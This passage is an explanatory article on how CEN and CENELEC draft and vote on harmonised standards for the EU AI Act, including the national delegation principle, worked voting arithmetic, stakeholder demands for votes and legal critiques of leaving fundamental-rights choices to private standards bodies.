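# The national delegation principle in CEN and CENELEC and the harmonised standards for the EU AI Act

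## How European AI standards are drafted and who votes on them

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations in Brussels that write European standards, CENELEC for electrotechnical subjects and CEN for most others. Each has 34 members, one per country; DIN, for example, represents Germany in CEN. Under the national delegation principle, each country takes part and votes through its national standards body, which presents one national position. Companies, consumer groups and trade unions have no vote, although many of the experts who write the standards come from them.

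The rule affects artificial intelligence through the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Act leaves much of the detail of its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to standards that CEN and CENELEC write. In 2021 the two organisations set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, which drafts these standards.

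### What a harmonised standard does

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figure or test method. Harmonised standards supply that detail. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the general law on European standards, defines a harmonised standard as one that a European standards organisation adopts at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in ten areas: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

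Article 40 of the Act gives these documents their legal force. Once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, authorities must presume that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission explains in its guidance on AI standards that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an authority with doubts about a system has to disprove conformity. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so a company that follows the standard on quality management still has to show by some other means that its training data are good enough.

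Compliance with a harmonised standard "is not compulsory" under the definition in Regulation 1025/2012, so a provider may make its own case that its system is, for example, accurate enough. But it must then interpret the Act's word "appropriate" itself, and an authority may interpret it differently. Following the cited standard avoids most of that risk, so a firm has good reason to follow it even where it would have preferred other wording. The people who decide the text of the standard therefore determine much of what the Act requires in practice.

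### From the Commission's request to a draft

Work on a harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a Commission decision that asks for specific standards by a set date. Before adopting the request, the Commission must consult the European standards organisations and the EU-funded bodies that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. A committee of member-state representatives also votes on it. CEN and CENELEC then have a month to accept or refuse the request. Their Technical Boards, on which each national standards body has one delegate, decide by weighted vote under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), in force since January 2026. Commission officials and invited organisations may attend the boards' general sessions but cannot vote.

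JTC 21 assigns drafting to working groups of individual experts. Its Working Group 2, "Operational aspects", is responsible for the draft on quality management, EN 18286 (DIN, 2026). National standards bodies appoint most of the experts, but the experts serve in a personal capacity, so an engineer appointed by DIN does not represent Germany. The rulebook still advises experts to know their country's position, to lower the risk that countries later reject the draft. Organisations with observer status in JTC 21 may also appoint experts. Commission officials attend and comment on whether a text fits the Act, but do not draft. The experts work by consensus, and countries do not vote at this stage.

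Countries are first represented as such in the technical committee, here JTC 21 itself. Each country sends one delegation, normally of no more than three people. Its national standards body must ensure that the delegation conveys "a national point of view that takes account of all interests affected". Representatives of the Commission and of other recognised organisations may attend as observers and receive the documents. The chair and the secretary must set aside their national views and cannot vote.

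The chair seeks unanimity on a draft or, failing that, consensus. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guidance page for voters, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests", so opposition from consumers or small firms could prevent consensus even if every country agreed. If the chair cannot reach consensus, a majority of the national members can send the draft forward, and the committee only has to record who remained opposed.

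### Enquiry, Formal Vote and citation

The Enquiry comes next and lasts twelve weeks, or sixteen if a national standards body asks in time. Anyone with an interest may comment. Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted* explains that the national standards bodies collect the comments in their own countries and pass them on to the committee. Each national standards body also votes to approve or disapprove the draft, or abstains. JTC 21 must then decide how to handle every comment, and if it meets to do so, it must make it easy for the commenters to take part. No one may formally discuss a draft at official meetings while it is out for a vote or for comment, so anyone who wants to change a colleague's mind in committee has to do so beforehand.

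The Formal Vote on the revised text follows and lasts eight weeks. Only national standards bodies take part. They cannot attach conditions to a yes and must give reasons for a no. Nobody can change the technical content afterwards, except in exceptional cases. Ordinarily, the committee may skip this vote only if the Enquiry vote was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes. CEN and CENELEC relaxed this condition for AI drafts in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the change an exceptional and temporary measure.

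Once a European standard has passed, the national standards bodies must adopt it unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. It gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed it against the Act and cited it in the Official Journal. National standards bodies and stakeholders do not vote on that decision.

### One vote worked through

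For each JTC 21 draft either CEN or CENELEC takes the lead, and the leading organisation's voting rules apply. Where CEN leads, a requested standard has to meet two conditions:

- at least 55% of the members who vote are in favour, and
- the countries in favour hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted.

CEN excludes abstentions from both calculations. It then counts the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 members from the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Norway and Iceland), known in the rulebook as "Blue-type" members. The other five are Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia.

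If all 34 members cast a Formal Vote on an AI standard and Germany, France and Austria vote against it, the result, based on the population figures CEN uses for 2026, is as follows.

| | All 34 members | 29 EEA members |
|---|---|---|
| Members in favour | 31 (91.2%) | 26 (89.7%) |
| Population of voting countries | 628.3 million | 456.2 million |
| Population in favour | 467.1 million (74.3%) | 295.0 million (64.7%) |
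| Outcome | passes | fails |

The draft passes the full count but fails the EEA count by about a third of a percentage point, even though 26 of the 29 EEA members support it. Because the two results differ, the draft becomes "pending". Under CEN's *Voting policy*, the technical committee then discusses the matter within two weeks and advises the Technical Board. If the board finds no consensus, its EEA members decide by weighted vote. If a draft instead passes the EEA count but fails the full count, CEN adopts it straight away. The five members outside the EEA therefore cannot force through or block a requested standard.

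The standard would pass if Austria abstained instead of voting no, because its nine million people would leave the calculation and the share in favour would rise to 66.0%. Germany and France together have exactly a third of the EEA population, so to block a standard they need an ally with at least about 7.6 million people. The result also depends on which organisation leads. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes, with fixed weights from 3 for Malta to 29 for Germany. Under those weights, the same three opponents hold 68 of the 333 EEA votes, and the standard passes with 79.6%.

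None of these figures reflects how divided opinion was within a country. Germany's entire population of 83.5 million counts as a no, whether DIN's stakeholders were unanimous or barely agreed.

### Two routes for a consumer group's objection

If a German consumer association reads the draft of EN 18286 and finds that people harmed by an AI system have no clear way to complain to its provider, it can raise this in Germany or at the European level, and may well do both.

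A German consumer association that objects to a European draft takes its objection to DIN's mirror committee, the national committee where stakeholders settle Germany's position. For EN 18286, this is a DIN committee called "Foundational standards and conformity". If the association persuades the committee, DIN sends the objection to JTC 21 as a German comment and can vote no, representing 18% of the EEA population. If it doesn't, DIN may cast that vote in favour, and the vote count won't reflect the objection, though the association can still submit it as a comment during the Enquiry. Even a German no vote is far from enough to block the draft, so consumer groups in other countries would have to win the same argument in their own mirror committees.

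The European route runs through ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation. ANEC is one of four bodies known as Annex III organisations, after the annex to Regulation 1025/2012 that sets the conditions for their EU funding. The others are SBS for small firms, ECOS for the environment and ETUC, the trade union confederation, for workers. As partner organisations of CEN and CENELEC they have these possibilities:

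- They may each send one observer to Technical Board meetings and, if the board approves, one to a technical committee such as JTC 21.
- Where they have observer status, they may appoint experts to the working groups, who write text alongside the experts from national standards bodies.
- They may comment on drafts. If they still object when the committee forwards a draft without consensus, the committee must record their opposition.

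They cannot vote in the technical committee, at the Enquiry, in the Formal Vote or on whether to accept a standardisation request. Other recognised observers cannot vote at these points either. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith's newsletter article on the draft, counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including ANEC, ETUC and Equinet, the network of equality bodies.

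ANEC therefore has its best chance of influencing a standard early, during drafting. If its expert persuades Working Group 2 to add a complaints procedure, the text will contain one before any country votes. ANEC took part in the work on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). If the working group refuses, ANEC can raise the point again as a comment and JTC 21 has to deal with it, but the national standards bodies can still approve the standard over ANEC's objection. ANEC's remaining option is to persuade some of those bodies, through their mirror committees, to vote no.

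### The law behind the rule, and the contrast with ETSI

Two provisions of the European Union's Regulation 1025/2012 establish this division between speaking and voting. Article 5 requires the European standards organisations to "encourage and facilitate" the representation and effective participation of all relevant stakeholders, above all through the EU-funded organisations. It lists the stages this covers: proposing and accepting new projects, technical discussion, commenting on drafts, revising existing standards, and sharing information about adopted ones. The list does not include the vote to adopt a standard. The duty is also weak, because a standards organisation can meet it by inviting ANEC to meetings, sending it the papers and answering its comments, without accepting any of its proposals.

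Regulation 2022/2480 added the other provision, Article 10(2a), in 2022. When the Commission requests a standard, only representatives of national standards bodies may now decide whether to accept the request, whether to take on the new projects it requires, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard.

ETSI, the third European standards organisation, deals with telecommunications. Companies join it directly and take part in its decisions as members, so a large manufacturer does not have to persuade a national committee first. The amendment removed the companies from the key decisions on requested standards. According to EUbusiness' *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (2022), the Commission's reason was that national standards bodies are best placed to ensure balanced consultation of stakeholders and respect for EU values, particularly in strategic areas such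 as cybersecurity.

CEN and CENELEC had much less to change, since countries already did the voting there. Their main adjustment was the double count, which keeps members from outside the EEA from deciding on requested standards. But the amendment also turned the two organisations' own rule on national voting into EU law for this class of standards. CEN and CENELEC can no longer give ANEC or a company a deciding vote on an AI Act standard just by changing their own rules, because the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the regulation.

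### Where the AI standards stand

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final AI Act appeared in the Official Journal, and set a deadline of April 2025. After the two organisations missed it, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026.

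Legislators then delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of these rules were due to apply. It cites the missing standards as one reason for the delay. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

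CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the requested standards, EN 18286:2026 on quality management systems for providers of AI, on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

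On 21 October the standard on quality management systems was still the only one cited under the AI Act, and European Parliament Research listed the rest as under development. JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in preparation, according to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal on standards. The 18 include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, none of which gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the Act. The drafts on risk management and trustworthiness are still in preparation. A provider can therefore rely on a cited standard for its quality management system under Article 17, but has none for accuracy, data quality or human oversight.

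## The case for voting by country, and the dispute over giving other groups a vote

CEN and CENELEC defended the national delegation principle in a December 2025 position paper, while the Commission was preparing to revise Regulation 1025/2012. They argue that a country's vote already reflects the interests of its companies, consumers and workers, so these groups do not need votes of their own. Consumer and environmental organisations reply that the system gives them too little influence, but in their written proposals they mostly ask for powers other than a vote.

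### The defence by CEN and CENELEC

According to CEN and CENELEC, each national standards body balances interests by bringing together industry, consumers, unions, academics and public authorities. These groups settle on a single national position, which the country then takes to the European level. On this view, a trade union that worries about software for screening job applicants can influence its country's vote and does not need its own.

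Taking part is also easier at the national level. A small Portuguese firm can send someone to a meeting in Lisbon and argue in Portuguese, which costs less than following a European working group.

CEN and CENELEC also object that a second set of votes would produce conflicting national and European positions. If German consumer groups helped DIN reach a compromise and DIN voted yes, ANEC could still vote no on behalf of European consumers. Consumers would then have influenced two votes on opposite sides, and the German firms that accepted the compromise would have less reason to accept the next one. This objection has some force, but ANEC can already comment against a draft that DIN supports, so a vote would only give formal weight to a conflict that already exists.

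Finally, they argue that technical arguments often matter more than votes. Experts write most of the text before any country votes, and an engineer who shows that a proposed accuracy test doesn't work may get it changed without a vote. This supports seeking a seat in the working group more than it supports refusing anyone a vote, because if votes matter so little, granting another would do little harm.

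Another argument for voting by country is that, under the rules, the organisations that vote must also adopt the result as a national standard.

### Do national positions carry every interest?

The defence depends on who sits in the mirror committees. ANEC and BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's consumer associations, say in *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024) that the rights of civil society groups in these committees vary considerably between countries, and that some national standards bodies charge them to take part. Some also charge people to read a draft during the supposedly public Enquiry. Public authorities, which CEN and CENELEC count among the interests that national bodies balance, have tended to withdraw from standards work as their budgets tightened.

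The argument about language is also weaker than it looks, because most of the documents are in English. ANEC and BEUC say that even experts who work only at national level, where participants may debate in their own language, need a high level of English.

ANEC and BEUC have an interest in showing that consumers lack influence, and they describe the system as a whole, without figures for the mirror committees on AI. They also cite Germany as a good example, because consumer organisations there take part through DIN's Consumer Council, and they want other countries to copy it. The claim that national bodies balance all interests may therefore be roughly true in some countries and false in others.

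AI makes the national route harder for consumer groups because few people understand both the technology and standardisation and are willing to represent consumers. ANEC estimated in the same paper that an organisation would need three full-time AI experts just to follow JTC 21's work for the AI Act. Few national consumer associations could afford that, so ANEC and BEUC think pooling the expertise at the European level makes more sense. They add that the Annex III organisations have direct access to CEN and CENELEC because civil society was so poorly represented, including in the national bodies.

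### A minority in every country

Even when a mirror committee is open to everyone, a minority's view can disappear from the national vote. Suppose each of the 34 mirror committees has 20 seats, consumer groups hold four of them, and each committee decides by simple majority. The consumer groups want a draft to include a complaints procedure, but everyone else opposes it, so they lose 16 to 4 in every committee. All 34 countries then vote for the draft without the procedure, and it gets 100% support, although 136 of the 680 committee members were against it.

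A fifth of the seats would not win a European vote either. Minorities also cannot combine across borders, which is a bigger problem. If trade unions and small firms hold two seats each and side with the consumer groups, the opponents have eight of 20 seats and lose 12 to 8 in every country, so the European count shows no opposition. If CEN instead pooled all 680 seats and required 65% support, the share it now requires by population, the draft would fail with 60% support.

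The effect of opposition also depends on how opponents are distributed among countries. Eleven opponents in each of the German, French and Austrian committees would control those three votes and could stop the draft from passing the EEA count, at least until the Technical Board took up the matter. Together they would hold 33 seats, about 5% of the total. Four times as many opponents, spread evenly over 34 countries, would not change any country's vote.

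The same thing can happen to a minority within industry, such as small developers who disagree with large ones. Turning each country's opinion into one vote can hide any minority view.

### How far the duty to seek consensus helps

Defenders of the system can answer that committees are not supposed to decide by counting votes in this way. National delegations have a duty to take account of all interests, and sustained opposition from an important part of those interests can prevent consensus in JTC 21. If consumer groups keep objecting in 34 countries and ANEC makes the same point in Brussels, they should be hard to ignore.

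The consensus requirement helps a minority most during drafting. The committee is late with the AI standards and a persistent objection delays it further, so it may prefer to add a complaints procedure and move on. But someone has to decide whether the opposition comes from an "important part" of the interests, and a majority of the national members can still send the draft forward without consensus.

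The duty helps objectors even less once voting starts. A draft that meets CEN's thresholds passes even if consumers still object. If a divided mirror committee leads its national standards body to abstain, that helps little, because abstentions do not count. If Germany abstained and the other 33 countries voted yes, the draft would still pass with 100% of the counted vote. The consensus rule gives a minority a hearing and some bargaining power, but it can't replace a vote when the majority has decided to go ahead.

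### The Commission's question about voting rights

The European Commission (2025) opened a public consultation on the revision in September 2025, aiming to make standard-setting faster and more inclusive, especially for small firms and startups. Its questionnaire asked respondents to rate possible measures from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The copy completed by the environmental organisation ECOS, *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision of Regulation (EU)*, reproduces the list. One measure would give voting rights to small firms, consumers and the other groups that the Annex III organisations represent. CEN and CENELEC strongly disagreed with it.

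The list also included an obligation to guarantee particular interests a minimum share in standardisation bodies and in technical committees that the EU co-finances. The Commission gave the example of a minimum share of small-firm representatives and "balanced voting rights".

The question on voting rights did not specify which votes the groups would get or how much weight those votes would carry, and the effect depends heavily on both. At present, when CEN leads and all 29 EEA members vote, at least 16 must support a requested standard. If the four Annex III organisations each had one vote in that count and all voted no, a draft would need support from 19 countries, which would matter in a close vote. But the organisations have no population, so unless the law gave them an artificial weight, they would not affect the 65% condition, which large countries use to block drafts.

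### What ECOS, ANEC and BEUC ask for

In its written answers, ECOS distinguishes access from effective participation, because an organisation may be free to attend and still have no effect on the text. Money is part of the problem. ECOS spent about €2.1 million on standards work in 2024, about €1.5 million of it from its EU grant, and it has to apply for expert funding in advance. If a committee overruns its schedule, an expert's funding may end before the negotiations do, and ECOS fears that others could use its absence to undo earlier agreements.

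ECOS wants to explore "alternative mechanisms to traditional voting rights", and suggests vetoes or binding opinions, because industry experts so outnumber civil society. Either would be stronger than a vote, and a veto would let one organisation stop a standard that all 34 countries supported. CEN and CENELEC could fairly ask why a body that depends largely on an EU grant should be able to overrule every national position. ECOS also doesn't say which subjects a veto or binding opinion would cover.

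ANEC and BEUC ask for neither votes nor vetoes in their 2024 paper. They want the Regulation to give the Annex III organisations a list of rights, including:

- the right to chair any technical body, which would let ANEC lead the search for consensus, although it would have to stay neutral;
- a formal right of opinion, which CEN and CENELEC already grant under their own rules;
- the right to appeal at any stage against the way a committee is developing a standard, and against the adoption of a standard from elsewhere, such as an international one;
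- a part in assessing whether a finished draft meets the Commission's request.

The last of these may be worth more than a vote. A standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and cited it, and outside consultants help the Commission check the drafts. According to a Commission report that ANEC and BEUC cite, only about 28% of the consultants' assessments from 2016 to 2020 were positive. ANEC and BEUC would replace the consultants with a Standardisation Scrutiny Board inside the Commission, whose members would include experts on fundamental rights and consumer issues. The board would also examine how the committee had worked, and could assess a draft negatively if one company had too much influence on the discussion. The national standards bodies would still cast all the votes, but a standard that ignored consumers would be less likely to gain legal effect.

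The two organisations also want to improve the national route. Under their proposals, civil society groups would take part free of charge, each country would name and fund a consumer organisation for standards work, and anyone could read drafts free during the Enquiry. ECOS also calls for national reform, because the system relies on national delegation. These changes would bring more consumer representatives into the mirror committees, but if all 34 committees rejected a group's position, no country's vote would reflect it.

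ANEC kept its demands moderate as the revision drew closer. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* reports that ANEC supports amendments that strengthen the system "rather than overhaul" it, and still wants a permanent assessment structure within the Commission. The dispute over voting rights is therefore narrower than the consultation question suggests. CEN and CENELEC reject votes for the Annex III organisations, but ANEC's published proposals leave the national vote in place, and ECOS wants something stronger than an ordinary vote.

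### The proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would strengthen the obligations of European and national standards organisations to ensure that small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities participate effectively, and would set new transparency and accountability requirements for these organisations. These duties would go beyond the weak one in Article 5 of the current regulation. Extending them to national bodies would address the complaint that some mirror committees are hard to enter.

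Neither this summary nor the first reaction from small firms mentions a vote for the Annex III organisations. SBS, the small-business association SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation would have had good reason to welcome one, but their press release, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), says that the present framework for stakeholder inclusiveness is "broadly upheld". The proposal therefore probably gives these groups no vote. The two accounts do not establish whether it keeps or weakens the 2022 rule that only national standards bodies decide on requested standards.

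The more likely threat to that rule is work outside CEN and CENELEC. The Commission wants to let other standards organisations, named Designated Standards Development Organisations in the press release, contribute to technical work when a need is urgent or highly specialised. Many standards organisations have companies or individuals as members, so a standard that one of them wrote and adopted alone could bypass the national vote. If they only draft the text and CEN or CENELEC still adopts it, the national bodies keep the decision. The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use common specifications, which are technical rules it adopts itself when suitable harmonised standards are missing. National standards bodies do not vote on these specifications.

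The three small-business organisations want both options to remain a strict last resort, because they fear fragmentation. They also worry that the proposal limits the role of stakeholder representatives to standards that the Commission requests. This would change little for the AI Act, since the Commission requests its harmonised standards. The organisations are concerned about funding too, because the proposal would make standards that support EU law free to read. National standards bodies earn part of their income by selling standards, so they would have to include more people with less sales revenue.

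OpenForum Europe, a Brussels group that promotes open technology, was more positive. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on its behalf and expected open-source communities to benefit significantly. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published with the same two partners on 3 December, still calls for stronger representation of small and medium-sized firms. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised openness specifically for AI standards in a request to the Commission, which the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November.

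The European Parliament and the Council must now both agree to the proposal before it becomes law. Governments are still gathering views. Sweden's government sent the text out for national comment on 6 November, according to Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering* (2026). Until a new regulation applies, national standards bodies will continue to decide on the AI standards that JTC 21 completes.

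## The case against leaving AI Act rules to private standards bodies

Some legal scholars question whether CEN and CENELEC should write the AI standards at all, which both sides take for granted in the dispute over votes for consumer groups and unions. They think elected legislators should decide the matters of fundamental rights that the standards will settle. The Commission replies that its supervision makes up for private drafting. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, accepted much of that reply in November 2026 but wanted more openness.

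### The critique of the 2021 draft

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 EU decision on product safety. In product law, legislators set general requirements and standards bodies supply the detail. The AI Act applies this method to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023) calls this extension to fundamental rights unprecedented in product law.

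Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies, since most providers would follow a standard rather than interpret the Act themselves. They also criticised the weak position of civil society in CEN and CENELEC. They added that the European Parliament has no binding veto over a harmonised standard. Its members vote on a word such as "appropriate" but cannot block the standard that later sets out what it means in practice.

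The legal scholar Martin Ebers made a similar case in *Standardizing AI* (2022), a chapter on the same draft. He argued that standards for AI involve ethical and legal judgements, and that the draft delegated too much power over these judgements to private bodies without democratic oversight. He also thought civil society had too few ways to influence the standards, and the courts had too few ways to control them after adoption.

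### What the final Act changed

The 2024 AI Act has two provisions that partly address the complaint about participation, though neither gives anyone a vote. Article 40 requires participants in standardisation to seek a balanced representation of interests and the effective participation of all stakeholders. The Commission must also consult an advisory forum, which includes members from industry and civil society, when it prepares a standardisation request.

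The other criticisms still apply. The requirements for high-risk systems remain general, and Parliament gained no veto. The Act lets people complain to an authority about an AI system but creates no new way to challenge a standard in court.

The final text also made it harder for the Commission to write the rules itself. Under the 2021 draft, it could adopt common specifications whenever it considered the standards insufficient or saw a specific concern about safety or fundamental rights. Article 41 requires it to request a standard first. It can adopt common specifications only if the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. Even then, it cannot adopt them if it has already cited a standard for the same requirements or expects to cite one within a reasonable time.

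### How large a gap in error rates is acceptable?

Critics of the standards process often argue together that the wrong people decide and that some of the questions are not technical. Software that screens job applicants shows how these two objections differ.

Suppose 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women apply, and the software wrongly rejects 100 of the men and 140 of the women. The Act requires systems to be appropriately accurate and providers to examine their data for bias, but it doesn't specify how large a gap between the groups is acceptable.

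Engineers can answer part of this question. With 1,000 people in each group, the true gap probably lies between about one and seven percentage points, but with only 100, the same difference in error rates could easily arise by chance. A standard can therefore state how many test cases a provider needs and how to calculate the uncertainty.

Suppose the developer can retrain the software so that it wrongly rejects 130 people in each group. The gap disappears and 10 more qualified women pass, but 30 more qualified men fail, so total wrong rejections rise from 240 to 260. No test can establish which version is better, because that depends on how many extra mistakes are acceptable in exchange for equal treatment.

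Choosing what to equalise also involves a value judgement. Suppose software screens two groups of 1,000 applicants, one with 500 qualified people and the other with 250. In both groups, it rejects 10% of the qualified applicants and passes 10% of the unqualified ones. In the first group, 450 qualified and 50 unqualified applicants pass, so 90% of those who pass are qualified. In the second, 225 qualified and 75 unqualified applicants pass, so the share is only 75%. To make that share the same in both groups, the error rates would have to differ.

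A standards body could avoid the issue by requiring each provider to set its own limit and document the reasons, but that would leave the choice to the company that sells the software.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho recognised the same problem in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter to the Commission. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a 2023 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna doubted that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy for such decisions.

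Defenders of standardisation can answer that product standards have always contained value judgements, such as how hot the outside of a toaster may become, and that nobody expects Parliament to set those limits. But a cooler toaster is safer for everyone who uses it, whereas a limit on the error gap may mean that some people miss out on a job so that others are treated equally. This is a difference of degree, and much of what the AI standards cover, such as the format of a log file, raises no such conflict. The objection is strongest for a small number of questions about rights.

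### Why a fairer vote would not be enough

If ANEC, the unions and small firms had votes in CEN, a wider range of people would choose the acceptable error gap. That would largely answer the objection that the wrong people decide. But a private committee would still choose between the interests of two groups of applicants, and an applicant who disliked the result could not vote its members out.

Moving the choice to Parliament would let legislators set a maximum gap, but large companies could still dominate the work on test methods, where a convenient choice of test data might make a system look fairer than it is. A complete answer therefore needs both fairer participation in the technical work and public decisions on questions of value.

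Ho-Dac, a volunteer expert on France's national standardisation committee for AI, has proposed that legislators take part when standards touch fundamental rights. She thinks standards can help engineers understand what those rights require, and that using them this way need not mean legislators have given up their own role.

The proposal's effect depends on what the legislators could decide. A member of Parliament who joined a working group would be outnumbered by experts with more time and usually more technical knowledge. Legislators would have more influence if they settled a short list of questions before drafting began, for example by stating in the standardisation request which kinds of error a provider must compare and how large a gap is acceptable. At present a committee of member-state representatives votes on the request, and Parliament does not.

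This would probably further delay a process that has already missed two deadlines. Legislators might also fail to agree on a figure, and the choice would then return to the standards bodies.

### The two court rulings

The Commission's defence relies partly on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. An Irish builder had sued the supplier of stone used under a Dublin youth centre after the building was damaged. The case depended on whether the stone met a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret such a standard.

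The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the work and its check of the final draft.

This partly answers Ebers's concern about judicial control. If a provider and an authority disagree about what EN 18286 means, a national court can refer the question to the Court of Justice of the EU. But interpreting a standard is different from deciding whether it should have set a stricter limit. A referral also requires a lawsuit, which may come years after companies have started using the standard.

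The 2024 judgment in *Public.Resource.Org* arose after two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, which CEN's members sell. The Commission refused, but the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. A consumer group can therefore ask the Commission for a cited AI standard instead of buying it, but only after the Enquiry and the Formal Vote are over.

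### What the Commission controls during drafting

In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards organisations produce, or for how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law. In its February 2026 reply to her, the Commission said that the quotation was incomplete because the same answer had mentioned its power to endorse or reject finished standards. It also accepted a "central role" before, during and after drafting, which is a considerably broader account of its responsibility than it gave in January 2025.

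The Commission controls the standardisation request before drafting begins. It can name the subjects a standard must cover and later refuse to cite a standard that omits them. But if the request repeats the Act's general wording, the drafters have to make the difficult choices.

During drafting, CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have helped stakeholders take part. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is applied. The officials can warn the experts early about text that the Commission would later reject.

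In February 2025 about a dozen officials, including some from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the draft AI standards. They found problems with the standards' structure and scope, the level of detail in the technical requirements, and how the standards fitted together. Such a review can reveal a missing requirement while the experts still have time to add it, but it gives the Commission no power to choose the content. According to the reply, the Commission may not interfere with a standard's technical substance once the standard meets its legal objectives.

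The Commission had more effect when it assessed ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for organisations that manage AI. If this standard had satisfied Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, Europe could have used it instead of writing its own. The Commission ruled it out because its purpose and concept of risk differ from the Act's. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, normally on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage the risks to its business well and still overlook harm to the people its software rejects.

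This is the best example of public control correcting a choice about values, because it settled whose risks count. But the Commission could rely on a definition in the Act. The Act does not define an acceptable error gap, so the Commission would find it harder to reject a standard that allowed a gap of four percentage points and demand one that allowed two.

### The final check and what can follow it

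The Commission chose to have its own staff, rather than outside consultants, assess the AI standards, but the staff apply the checklist written for the consultants. Under that checklist, a standard should match the legislation, contain reproducible tests, leave no room for arbitrary choices and avoid interpreting legal requirements.

These criteria can conflict over the error gap. Setting a maximum gap in the standard means interpreting the word "appropriate", while leaving the gap to the provider allows an arbitrary choice. Under the checklist, requirements should also concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. That suits a machine better than a quality management system, which consists largely of demands on the company. The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard, but the checklist gives its officials little help in deciding whether a value judgement is right.

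Once a standard has been cited, Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012 allows a member state or the European Parliament to file a formal objection if the standard doesn't fully satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Parliament can force the Commission to reconsider, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were right that it has no veto. The procedure works well when a standard omits something the Act requires, but badly for the error gap, because an objector would have to show that a particular figure breaches a law that doesn't specify one.

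ANEC cannot file such an objection and would have to persuade a government or Parliament to do so. Ho-Dac notes that the EU courts can hear actions for annulment arising from this procedure. A government can bring one easily, but a private association must show that the decision concerns it directly, which is difficult for a group that represents consumers in general.

Of these tools, only common specifications let the Commission replace the content of a standard. It could set a maximum error gap itself, after consulting the advisory forum and putting the measure to a vote by member-state representatives. Public authorities would then make the choice, although Parliament would still not vote on it. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power, but said it would reconsider if finished standards failed its assessment. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left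 by the delays. The Commission cannot use common specifications for quality management as long as EN 18286 remains cited.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry into secrecy

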